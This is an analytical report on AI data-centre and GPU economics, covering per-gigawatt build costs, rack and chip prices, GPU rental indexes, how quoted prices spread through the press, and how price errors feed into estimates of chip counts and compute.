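This pays for about 256,000 GPUs, at $185,000 each including the building. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Blackwell racks costs $40.5 billion. The new generation costs only 17% more per gigawatt, even though each rack costs more than twice as much, because each rack also draws far more power and a gigawatt powers fewer of them. Bernstein's totals for computing speed imply about 5,900 Blackwell racks per gigawatt. If buildings again account for $15 billion, each Blackwell rack costs about $4.3 million, close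 to other estimates for the GB300.

The total depends on the price of a rack and the number of GPUs per gigawatt, and analysts dispute both. With Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million per rack, the total falls to about $42.7 billion. With Nvidia's plan for 400,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, which relies on racks running well below their rated power, it rises to about $65.6 billion. That site would cost the most but also hold the most hardware, so a low cost per gigawatt can mean fewer chips.

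Bernstein calculated that a billion dollars buys 189 exaflops (quintillions of operations a second) with Vera Rubin, 1.8 times the 106 it buys with Blackwell. Bernstein's speeds correspond to 8-bit arithmetic and include operations the chips skip because they involve zeros. At 16 bits, a gigawatt of the newer Vera Rubin hardware has a peak speed of about 1,020 exaflops, compared with about 1,070 for Blackwell, and the Vera Rubin site costs 17% more.

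At an Nvidia conference in Berlin in October 2026, Huang put the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, including land, power, the building, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling. That is 6% above Bernstein's Vera Rubin figure. The gap was much wider a year earlier, when *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), published by Investing.com, reported a Bernstein estimate of $35 billion against Nvidia's $50 to $60 billion. Bernstein assumed $5.9 million per GB200 rack, including $2.5 million for buildings and plant, and thought Nvidia's figure was probably for later generations of hardware.

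Epoch AI, which is neither a bank nor a seller, estimated in November 2025 that the typical cost was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Per gigawatt of total facility power, which is how Bernstein counts, Epoch AI put the cost closer to $30 billion, below Bernstein's $35 billion.

| Estimate | Hardware | What the gigawatt measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
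| Bernstein, autumn 2025 | GB200 | Whole facility | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical large US sites | Servers only | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical large US sites | Whole facility | about $30 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | Whole facility | $40.5 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | Whole facility | $47.3 billion |
| Huang, October 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | $50 billion |

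Nishball, Patel and Cheang expected capital cost per watt to rise with Vera Rubin, but found only a small increase, from $37.4 for the GB300 to $38.1. They argued that Nvidia was charging less than it could. Their figures date from May. Bernstein's rack estimates come to about $41 per watt of rack power because they use higher memory prices.

### Cheap electricity, scarce power

A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At $0.15 each, which Bernstein considers a high price, that costs $1.3 billion. Bernstein spreads the $47.3 billion over six years, so depreciation is $7.9 billion a year, six times the electricity bill. With Epoch AI's lower price and average power draw, electricity for a gigawatt of GB200 racks and their cooling costs about $0.6 billion a year, 7% of the yearly total.

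Six years may be too long to use a rack, though a building lasts longer than that. Epoch AI uses yearly charges, including a return on capital, of 24% of upfront cost for computing equipment and 13% for facilities. At those rates, Bernstein's site would cost $9.7 billion a year before electricity. The racks are 68% of the construction cost but 80% of that yearly charge, because the owner has to replace them sooner. Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour would be about 12% of the total. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible, with eight to ten employees at the largest sites. That headcount looks very low, but several hundred well-paid technicians would still cost far less than the electricity.

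Power can still stop a project, because a site needs a grid connection or its own power plant before it can use any electricity. Epoch AI found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. If Bernstein's $32.3 billion of racks sat idle for a year without power, they would lose about $5.4 billion of value on a six-year depreciation schedule, equal to the cost of four years of electricity. Their owner should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price to get power sooner. Even at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the yearly bill would be $2.6 billion, a third of Bernstein's depreciation.

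Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models data-centre returns in different countries, also found that the time it takes to get power matters most, with energy prices and tax incentives secondary. Huang similarly argued that a one-gigawatt site earns about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay postpones $10 billion of revenue. His revenue figure looks high. Spread over Bernstein's 256,000 GPUs, it is nearly $18 per GPU-hour, about twice the highest list price that the neocloud Nebius charges for a B300. Reaching it would require selling finished AI services or renting out Rubin GPUs at rates far above Blackwell's.

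Power is only one possible bottleneck. Nishball and colleagues considered data-centre capacity the main limit on AI computing in 2025 and chip production the main limit in early 2026. By mid-2026 they counted financing among the largest obstacles.

### Rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Earlier in 2025, people generally expected rents for older GPUs to fall as Blackwell arrived, and that June Amazon cut its prices for some H100, H200 and A100 rentals by as much as 45%, according to ARPU.

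Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, Observer reported. But some H100 contracts renewed early in the year kept their rates from two or three years before, according to SemiAnalysis.

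Other measures also show rents rising, but by different amounts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an October analysis by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rents since January had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and only 35% for the H100. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, which includes prices from the data firm Silicon Data, reports that rents for older Nvidia GPUs rose instead of falling. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that the B200's price for immediate rental more than doubled in six weeks. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its list prices on 1 October.

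| GPU and type of price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Silicon Data | just under $2 (January) | nearly $3 (August) | about +50% |
| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) | +17% |
| B200, immediate rental | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | +114% |
| B200, Silicon Data | just under $5 (January) | $5.50–5.80 (August) | over 10% |
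| B300, Nebius list price | $7.85 (September) | $9.50 (October) | +21% |

The prices differ because they cover different contract lengths and sellers. Contract length alone has a large effect. In July, Nishball and colleagues put a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand, especially from AI agents working on long tasks and from image and video generation. Supply also tightened. AI developers renewed their contracts for old Hopper clusters, so those GPUs did not return to the market. Server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs rose, and some operators postponed purchases.

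Over the same period, the AI services that run on these GPUs became cheaper. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Both can happen at once because a GPU now produces far more text. Nishball, Patel and Cheang showed that software improvements raised a B300's output on DeepSeek R1 from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000.

### What higher rents do to depreciation

Companies disagree about how long a GPU lasts. Many depreciate theirs over six years, but Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, and the head of the French cloud company Scaleway assumes three. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating their depreciation by assuming long lives for their hardware. Depreciating a GB200 GPU over six years instead of five lowers the yearly expense from $10,800 to $9,000.

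Rents in 2026 support the longer estimates of useful life. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above a straight-line decline to zero over six years. Some H100 renewals now run through 2028. By the cost table above, an H100 already paid for costs about $0.46 an hour to house, power and maintain, so even the low rent of October 2025 was well above the running cost.

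If a site has no spare power, it can be worth replacing an old GPU that still makes money. Bernstein expects some operators to face this choice. A GB300 needs about as much power as 1.5 H100s, which would earn about $3.45 an hour at March's one-year rate. On a six-year contract at $4.00 an hour, the GB300 would earn about $0.55 more, but the capital charge on a new one is about $1.80, so replacing the H100s would lose money. At the GB300's one-year rate of $6.75, replacement would be profitable if rents stayed high long enough to cover the purchase.

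The case for long GPU lives is weakest where it depends on future rents, because rents rose due to a shortage that could end. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, a cloud executive says the people who expected GPUs to be scrap in five years were completely wrong, but the newsletter's author wonders whether the industry is taking too much credit. NVIDIA points out that the A100 is still in commercial use six years after its launch, but it also wants lenders to accept old GPUs as collateral. It says it may support the resale value of equipment for up to 25% of some projects, which suggests that lenders are not yet confident about what a six-year-old GPU is worth.

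### Why rent is a poor measure of cost

A GB200 that costs a hyperscaler $1.86 an hour to own rents for $4.00 at SemiAnalysis's retail rate. The gap covers the seller's profit and idle hours, and the higher costs of smaller sellers. It also changes constantly. The H100's one-year rent was 20% above Patel and Nishball's ownership cost of $1.42 an hour in October 2025 and 65% above it by March 2026. The rent rose by $0.65 an hour, though most owners had bought their machines years earlier.

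Nvidia's revenue guarantees give a better idea of a neocloud's costs, because Nishball and colleagues expect a neocloud that has to rely on them to earn a return of zero or slightly less. Their example guarantee, at the low end of the range, averages $2.36 an hour for a GB300 over six years. The market rate was about 1.7 times that for a six-year contract and nearly three times that for a one-year contract.

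Prices in large private contracts can be even further from cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that SpaceX's deals to supply computing to Anthropic and Google bring in three and four times as much revenue per megawatt as other providers' deals, although its costs are about the same.

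## Where do the published prices come from?

Most published rack prices are estimates from a few analysts, and the press repeats them far more often than anyone checks them. The best evidence comes from real orders. In November 2025 the data-centre operator IREN disclosed a $5.8 billion purchase that works out at roughly $4 million per GB300 rack, close to Morgan Stanley's later estimate for hyperscalers. But few companies disclose both the value of an order and the quantity ordered.

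### Nvidia's accounts and statements

Nvidia's accounts show its revenue but not what buyers pay for a rack. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion for what it calls compute. Calculating an average price from that requires the number of units sold, which Nvidia has rarely disclosed. Compute revenue also includes CPUs, software and rented cloud capacity, although software and cloud brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

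Many of Nvidia's customers are server makers, which sell finished servers at a higher price. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia sold the eight GPUs in an H100 server for $195,000, while the whole server cost about $270,000. The other $75,000 went to other suppliers or counted as networking revenue, so an average price based on Nvidia's compute revenue would be well below what the final buyer paid.

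Executives' remarks give a price without saying exactly what it covers. The best-known example is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's figure of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell chip, which he qualified soon afterwards. Official list prices have almost disappeared. Epoch AI thinks the DGX A100 server, launched at $199,000 in 2020, may be the last flagship AI product for which Nvidia published a list price.

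### Component models

A component model can estimate a chip's production cost fairly accurately and still be far off on its price, because the analyst has to assume a profit margin. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%, according to Fierce Electronics' *Blackwell platform puts Nvidia in higher realm for cost and energy*. Epoch AI's production cost estimate for the B200 implies a price of about $42,700 at an 85% margin, compared with $25,600 at 75%.

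These models are still the best way to estimate how a change in the parts, such as more expensive memory, would affect a price, but they are much weaker evidence of what a particular buyer paid.

### Company filings

American listed companies report major contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a Form 8-K. TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* describes one that IREN filed on 3 November 2025. IREN agreed to buy GPUs and ancillary equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, and to provide Microsoft with GB300 capacity at four data centres with a total of about 200 megawatts for computing equipment. If the Dell order fills that capacity and each rack draws its rated 135 kilowatts, the price follows:

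$5.8 billion / 200 MW = $29 million per megawatt

200 MW / 135 kW = about 1,480 racks

$5.8 billion / 1,480 = about $3.9 million per rack, or $54,000 per GPU

The racks also share the site's power with switches and storage. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, so IREN's sites would hold about 96,000. At that count, the price is about $4.4 million per rack, or $60,000 per GPU. Both results include any ancillary equipment Dell supplies, so the racks alone probably cost less.

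According to the same filing, Microsoft will pay about $9.7 billion in rent over five years, or roughly $2.10 to $2.30 per GPU-hour, depending on which of the two GPU counts is used. It will prepay 20% of each tranche, about $1.9 billion in all, equal to a third of what IREN owes Dell. The hourly rate does not account for the value of that early payment.

IREN's May 2026 order for air-cooled Blackwell servers instead of racks was priced at $1.6 billion for 60 megawatts, or about $27 million per megawatt. The price includes services and warranties, and IREN pays only after delivery, according to *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The lower figure doesn't show that prices fell, because the 60 megawatts may include cooling and air-cooled servers use their power differently.

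The total value of an order isn't enough to work out the price of a rack. In June 2026 the operator Digi Power X (2026) announced a $35 million commitment to buy Vera Rubin systems. If all of it went to complete racks, it would buy five at $7 million each or four at $8.75 million each, and both prices are within the range of published estimates.

A GPU count alone doesn't give a price either. The Indian company AM Intelligence ordered about 9,000 Rubin GPUs, enough for 125 racks, but Nvidia has not disclosed the value of the order. NDTV Profit's *$8 Billion AI Bet* puts $8 billion and 9,000 GPUs in the same headline, which works out to $889,000 per GPU. But the $8 billion is the planned spending on 200 megawatts, and the GPUs will occupy only 30. A proportional share is $1.2 billion, or $133,000 per GPU, and that covers the whole data centre, not just the GPUs.

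### Public buyers, customs records and resellers

Universities and governments often publish the value of the contracts they award, sometimes with an itemised list. These awards can be as informative as company filings, but the buyers are usually small and may get an academic discount. The published value often includes installation and several years of support.

Customs records are harder to use. An importer declares a value, a quantity and a tariff category, and one category can cover many kinds of computer. If a company ships a rack between its own subsidiaries, the declared value may not be a market price. Epoch AI relies on company statements, press reports and analysts for its Nvidia prices.

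Resellers' list prices are easy to find but usually higher than what large customers pay. In Epoch AI's small collection of public listings, H100 servers were listed at about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. Sellers have little reason to update these prices, since large customers never pay them. SemiAnalysis estimated that hyperscalers paid $190,000 for such a server in 2025, or about $24,000 per GPU.

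Researchers nevertheless use list prices. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster from second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, gave $600,000 as the manufacturer's suggested retail price of a new eight-GPU B200 system. A server with the newer B300 sells for less, about $550,000 in the United States. Their comparison also prices the used H100 and A100 as bare GPUs but the B200 as a complete system, which makes the B200 look like worse value than it is.

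Second-hand prices give lenders and owners some idea of what an old GPU will fetch, though they are little help in estimating the price of new racks. The V100 launched at $10,000 in 2018. Cao and colleagues paid $215 for one in May 2024 and $170 two months later, and by March 2026 the same model cost about $60 in bulk. By then the 40 GB A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900.

### Quotes from unnamed sources

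Trade journalists often get prices before anyone else. But they may favour extreme prices because those make better stories, and readers can't tell who paid them or what they included. Some data-centre managers told Fierce Electronics that they had paid $60,000 to $80,000 for a single H100. That may well be true, since the chip was scarce in 2023, but it is two to three times Epoch AI's average for that year.

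Epoch AI found a similar spread for the H800, the version of the H100 for China. One article gave street prices of $35,000 to $69,000, and Epoch AI considers the upper end almost certainly unrepresentative. The GB300 quote of $6 to $6.5 million that Tom's Hardware published also looks unrepresentative.

### How a rental index works

A rental index measures the hourly price of using a GPU. SemiAnalysis publishes two for the H100, and they can move in opposite directions.

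The simpler published price covers one-year contracts. Every month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and checks it against real transactions, some of which it arranged itself. The published price appears to be the midpoint of that range. For March 2026 the range was $2.00 to $2.70 and the published price was $2.35.

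SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the other index, which combines prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces every hour. Each provider counts once an hour, and the index is a weighted average:

index = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The SemiAnalysis index is a weighted average of providers' prices. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces but doesn't publish the weights. If a hyperscaler charges $4 with a weight of 2 and a neocloud charges $2 with a weight of 1, the index is $3.33. If the hyperscaler's price feed then failed for an hour, the index would drop to $2.00 even though no price had changed. To prevent this, SemiAnalysis keeps using the provider's last price for a limited time.

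It also rejects implausible jumps, which keeps errors out but could delay the recording of a real price change. For the H100, it blends in survey data gradually so that a new survey doesn't cause a sudden jump. The B200 and A100 indexes have no survey data.

The table shows H100 rents per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand price | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
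| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose 38% while the composite index fell slightly. SemiAnalysis's explanation of the rental market suggests why. Providers change their posted prices only occasionally, so a shortage fills data centres before it raises those prices. Most rental business is done under private contracts of six months or more, and posted prices tend to lag behind them. An index that relies on posted prices can therefore miss the start of a shortage.

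Indexes from different firms disagree even more. In January 2026, Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2, while SemiAnalysis's composite was $2.82. For the B200, Silicon Data's figure was the higher one, at just under $5 in January compared with SemiAnalysis's $3.68 in April. A B200 therefore rents for about 2.5 times as much as an H100 by Silicon Data's figures, but about 1.3 times as much by SemiAnalysis's.

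These differences will matter more if investors start to trade on the indexes. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Each contract represents a month's rent of one GPU, or about $2,200 for an H100 at that month's prices. CME planned to start trading on 5 October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have approval from the American futures regulator by then.

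### Ranking the sources

The table ranks the sources by how well they establish what a buyer pays for a complete rack. Earnings reports would rank first for the average chip price across all customers.

| Source | What it can establish | Who pays the price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders, and filings that give value and size | Price of a real order | Often neoclouds | Bundled items, uncertain GPU count |
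| Public procurement awards | Price of a real order | Universities and governments | Discounts, long support contracts |
| Earnings reports | Seller's total revenue | All customers, including server makers | Mixed products, few unit counts |
| Component models | Production cost, effect of each part | A typical buyer the analyst has in mind | Assumed margin |
| Resellers' list prices | Rough ceiling for a small buyer | Few large buyers | Out of date, no discounts |
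| Unnamed sources | Early sign of a change | Often unclear | Extreme cases, unclear contents |
| Customs records | Shipments and declared values | Importers | Broad categories, internal prices |
| Rental indexes | Direction of rents | Renters | No purchase price |

Orders rank first because a buyer agreed to pay the price. The purchase orders that Data Gravity reviewed are better than IREN's filing because they list the contents and the number of racks, though they come from one kind of buyer. Component models rank above list prices because an analyst can correct a wrong margin, while a list price doesn't show the usual discount.

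### How numbers change in retelling

Tom's Hardware reported Morgan Stanley's May 2026 estimate inconsistently within a single article, and credited a social-media account with passing on the bank's figures. According to the text, a hyperscaler would pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack and $55,000 for each GPU, and the rack's memory would cost 435% more than the GB300's. The headline gives $7.8 million as the cost "to build" the rack, $50,000 as the GPU price and 485% as the increase in memory cost.

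The wrong percentage makes little difference. A 435% rise takes the GB300's $0.37 million of memory to $2.0 million, and a 485% rise would take it to about $2.2 million. The wrong GPU price understates the cost of a rack by $360,000. The serious mistake is the phrase "to build", because a reader who took $7.8 million as Nvidia's cost and applied a 75% margin would get a price of $31 million.

The correct figure, 435%, is the increase in the cost of all the memory in a rack, although Mujtaba's headline for Wccftech called it a "memory price surge". Much of that increase comes from buying more memory rather than paying more per gigabyte, because the new rack has about three times as much CPU memory as the GB200 and far more flash storage.

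Later reports also tend to cite only one end of a price range. In March, Tom's Hardware reported quotes of $5 to $7 million for the Vera Rubin rack, but the May article gave the earlier figure as "around $7 million". Morgan Stanley's price is 30% higher than the middle of the original range, but only 11% higher than $7 million.

### Where the $3 million GB200 came from

The $3 million price of a GB200 rack dates from before anyone could buy one. At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, Dylan Patel, chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Fierce Electronics that a rack would cost "up to $3 million". Nvidia had not announced a price and planned to ship the rack later that year. HSBC also estimated $3 million in May, and Epoch AI records the same estimate from other analysts in mid-2024.

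These estimates were probably based on little besides Huang's chip price. At $40,000 each, 72 GPUs come to $2.9 million, so anyone could reach about $3 million without knowing what the rest of the rack cost. Reports soon dropped the words "up to" and presented a maximum as a typical price.

Several of the later figures that seem to confirm the early guess of $3 million come from Patel's own firm, and articles that repeat it without a source of their own add no evidence. The later estimates from HSBC and from Tom's Hardware's source are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the guess was about right.

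### Epoch AI's datasets

Epoch AI maintains the main open collections of this information. Its hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators, and anyone can download and reuse the data with credit. The database includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable AI model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for such work.

Epoch AI's database takes specifications such as speed and chip size from manufacturers' datasheets, and release prices from news coverage and archives of hardware prices. Epoch AI leaves a field empty when it has no information or the field doesn't apply, as with the market price of a chip that its maker never sells. Recent Nvidia chips have no official list price, so their release prices are only as reliable as the press reports they come from. The database is therefore much more useful for checking specifications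 than for finding what a buyer pays today.

Epoch AI's separate dataset of chip sales is better for prices because it gives a range for each chip, often for each year. The ranges still involve judgement. For the GB200, the evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000 of Nvidia revenue per GPU, but Epoch AI used $33,000 to $42,000, which it called a "somewhat unprincipled widening". It also raised its 2024 range for the H100 above the reported prices, partly to allow for revenue from complete servers.

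*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 90 were cloud rents and only 52 were purchase prices, about two per chip. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate production costs for Google's TPUs. Their estimates of training costs were about twice as high on average when based on cloud rents as when based on hardware and energy. They expected the rents to overstate costs because most developers own their chips or have private deals.

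### Checking a quoted price

1. Find the date of the price, which may be much older than the article. A Vera Rubin quote from early 2026 probably assumes memory at less than half its third-quarter price.
2. Identify the buyer, since a hyperscaler's price is usually lower than a small buyer's.
3. Work out which layer the price covers by dividing it by the number of GPUs. For Blackwell, $30,000 to $40,000 usually means a chip or board, $43,000 to $69,000 a complete rack, and more than $90,000 a whole data centre.
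4. List the contents, especially flash storage, CPU memory, networking, installation and warranty. Check the payment terms too, since a large prepayment makes a low price less of a bargain.
5. Trace the number to the person or company that first produced it, and count all the articles that lead back there as one source. If the trail ends with someone unnamed, look for an order or a filing before relying on the price.

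## How do price errors carry into forecasts of AI compute?

When a forecaster estimates the number of chips by dividing spending by price, an error in the price causes an error of about the same size in the count. If GPUs sold for 10% less than the forecaster assumed, the same spending bought about 11% more of them. If the forecast starts from a site's power supply instead, a wrong price changes the estimated cost but hardly changes the number of chips.

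Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia GPUs were within about 15% of Nvidia's disclosed totals. Its largest known error, nearly 80% on Amazon's Trainium2, was not caused by price. Vera Rubin will be harder to estimate because published rack prices range from $5 million to $9.1 million.

### Why forecasters need prices

Chip makers publish their revenue, but rarely how many chips they sold. AI developers' spending often reaches the press, and satellite images show how large some data centres are. A price connects these facts to amounts of computing:

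chips sold = revenue / price

compute a budget buys = budget / price × compute per chip

cost of a cluster = chips × price

In the first two formulas, a price that is too high makes the answer too low. In the third, the estimated cost is wrong by the same percentage as the price.

The price per GPU also has to cover the same equipment as the revenue it is divided into. Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue by the $43,000 per GPU of a complete GB200 rack, instead of the roughly $37,000 that Nvidia books as compute, would undercount the GPUs by 14%.

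For a company that rents GPUs, the relevant price is the hourly rate. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so $10 billion would rent about 1.14 million GB300 GPUs at the six-year contract rate of $4.00 an hour, but only 676,000 at the one-year rate of $6.75. Neither number is an estimate of Anthropic's fleet, because it also uses cheaper TPU and Trainium chips, but contract length alone changes the GPU count by a factor of 1.7.

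### From Nvidia's revenue to a count of GPUs

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue for the quarter and assume that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware.
2. Split that revenue among chips, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they report earnings. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, for example, and made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the next.
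3. Choose a price range for each chip, which is $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.
4. Divide each chip's revenue by its price to get the number sold.
5. Convert to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with the H100's. A GB200 GPU counts as 2.53.

For the quarter to January 2025, with the midpoints of the ranges, the calculation is:

$11 billion × 97% = $10.7 billion

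$10.7 billion / $37,200 = about 287,000 GPUs

287,000 × 2.53 = about 725,000 H100-equivalents

The price range alone gives counts from 254,000 to 323,000. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, and two-thirds of 287,000 is 191,000, close to the 201,000 listed for the last calendar quarter of 2024 in the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty in price and other inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws many random combinations of these inputs, calculates the count for each, and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

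Anyone who reuses Epoch AI's data should check which price each column uses. Epoch AI estimated the number of H100s sold in 2024 using an average price of about $28,000, but the total cost column in the January 2026 version multiplies the same chips by a flat $25,000. For the third quarter of 2024, that gives $19.8 billion, 11% less than the $22.2 billion at $28,000.

### Nvidia's first $20 billion of Rubin

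Nvidia had booked no Rubin revenue by the end of its July 2026 quarter, according to Epoch AI. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that the first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion the next quarter. Nvidia announced the figure on 17 November, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates the latest update of its sales data to a week later.

The number of GPUs that $20 billion in revenue represents depends on what else that revenue includes. The table assumes that Nvidia sold all the GPUs in 72-GPU racks.

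| What the revenue covers | Revenue per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, at $55,000 each | $3.96 million | 5,050 | 364,000 |
| Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and networking chips | $4.86 million | 4,120 | 296,000 |
| BofA's average selling price | $6 million | 3,330 | 240,000 |
| Complete racks at Morgan Stanley's price | $7.8 million | 2,560 | 185,000 |

The highest count is unlikely because Rubin customers also buy Nvidia's CPUs and switch chips. The lowest is also unlikely because Nvidia doesn't supply everything in a $7.8 million rack. Nvidia's own chips plus the CPU memory it may resell come to almost exactly BofA's $6 million. The most plausible count is therefore between 240,000 and 296,000.

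Converting Rubin to H100-equivalents adds a larger uncertainty than that. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds and notes that the choice of format usually doesn't matter, but it does for Rubin. One Rubin GPU is worth 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16 bits, so 240,000 of them equal 2.1 million H100s or just under 1 million, depending on the format.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a count of TPUs

Google doesn't say how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, its main supplier. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. Its executives said custom accelerators made up 65 to 70% of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion, and the rest was networking. Meta, the other large customer, disclosed that it had paid Broadcom about $987 million. That leaves $7 to $7.5 billion from Google. Similar reasoning gives about $12 billion for 2025.

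The price depends on Broadcom's margin, which Epoch AI puts between 50 and 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at a 65% margin, which is 43% more.

Epoch AI also has to guess which TPUs Google bought, and this can affect its compute estimate more than the price does. At Epoch AI's median prices, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the small v5e chip or 244,000 of its successor, the v6e. The v6e chips provide three times as much computing power in total, because each is nearly five times as fast. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer chips and lowered its estimates of Broadcom's margin. Its estimate of Google's computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5% and of their total cost by 3%.

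The simulated ranges are therefore wider for TPUs than for Nvidia's GPUs. The table gives Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for the last quarter of 2024.

| Chip | Median units | 90% range | High end / low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 325,000 | 251,000–424,000 | 1.7 |
| Google TPU v6e | 173,000 | 118,000–242,000 | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 134,000 | 86,000–192,000 | 2.2 |
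| Google TPU v5e | 301,000 | 184,000–443,000 | 2.4 |

These ranges account only for the errors that Epoch AI anticipated, so an unexpected error in an assumption, such as Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, would make them too narrow.

Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. TPU prices may also become harder to estimate because Google has started selling the chips to outside customers, who presumably pay more than Google does. Epoch AI plans to use an average price across all buyers.

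### How the estimates compared with disclosures

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with two company figures. In late 2025 Jensen Huang gave total sales of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China, and in February 2026 Amazon reported how many Trainium2 chips it had.

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
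| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but with the two dies in each package counted separately, so the comparable number is 3 million packages.

Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which gives total sales of 4.2 million at an average of roughly $30,000. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million GPUs, and Huang is unlikely to have rounded that down to 4 million. Either he rounded the revenue heavily, or some of the revenue Epoch AI assigned to Hopper came from other products, such as servers, software or cheaper GPUs.

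The Hopper comparison is also a weaker test than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the mistake pushed its H100 and H200 count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. The prices therefore already reflect Nvidia's figure, so the two totals are bound to be fairly close.

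Blackwell is the better test, and Epoch AI's prices for it may be too high. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, the 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs in its estimate cost about $100 billion. If the same revenue came from 3 million GPUs, the average price would be $33,400, near the bottom of the GB200 range and below the whole GB300 range.

Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving enough revenue to Blackwell to remove the 300,000 extra Hoppers would add only about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of what is missing. Some Blackwell buyers chose the cheaper B100 or B200 instead of the GB200, which could account for part of the rest.

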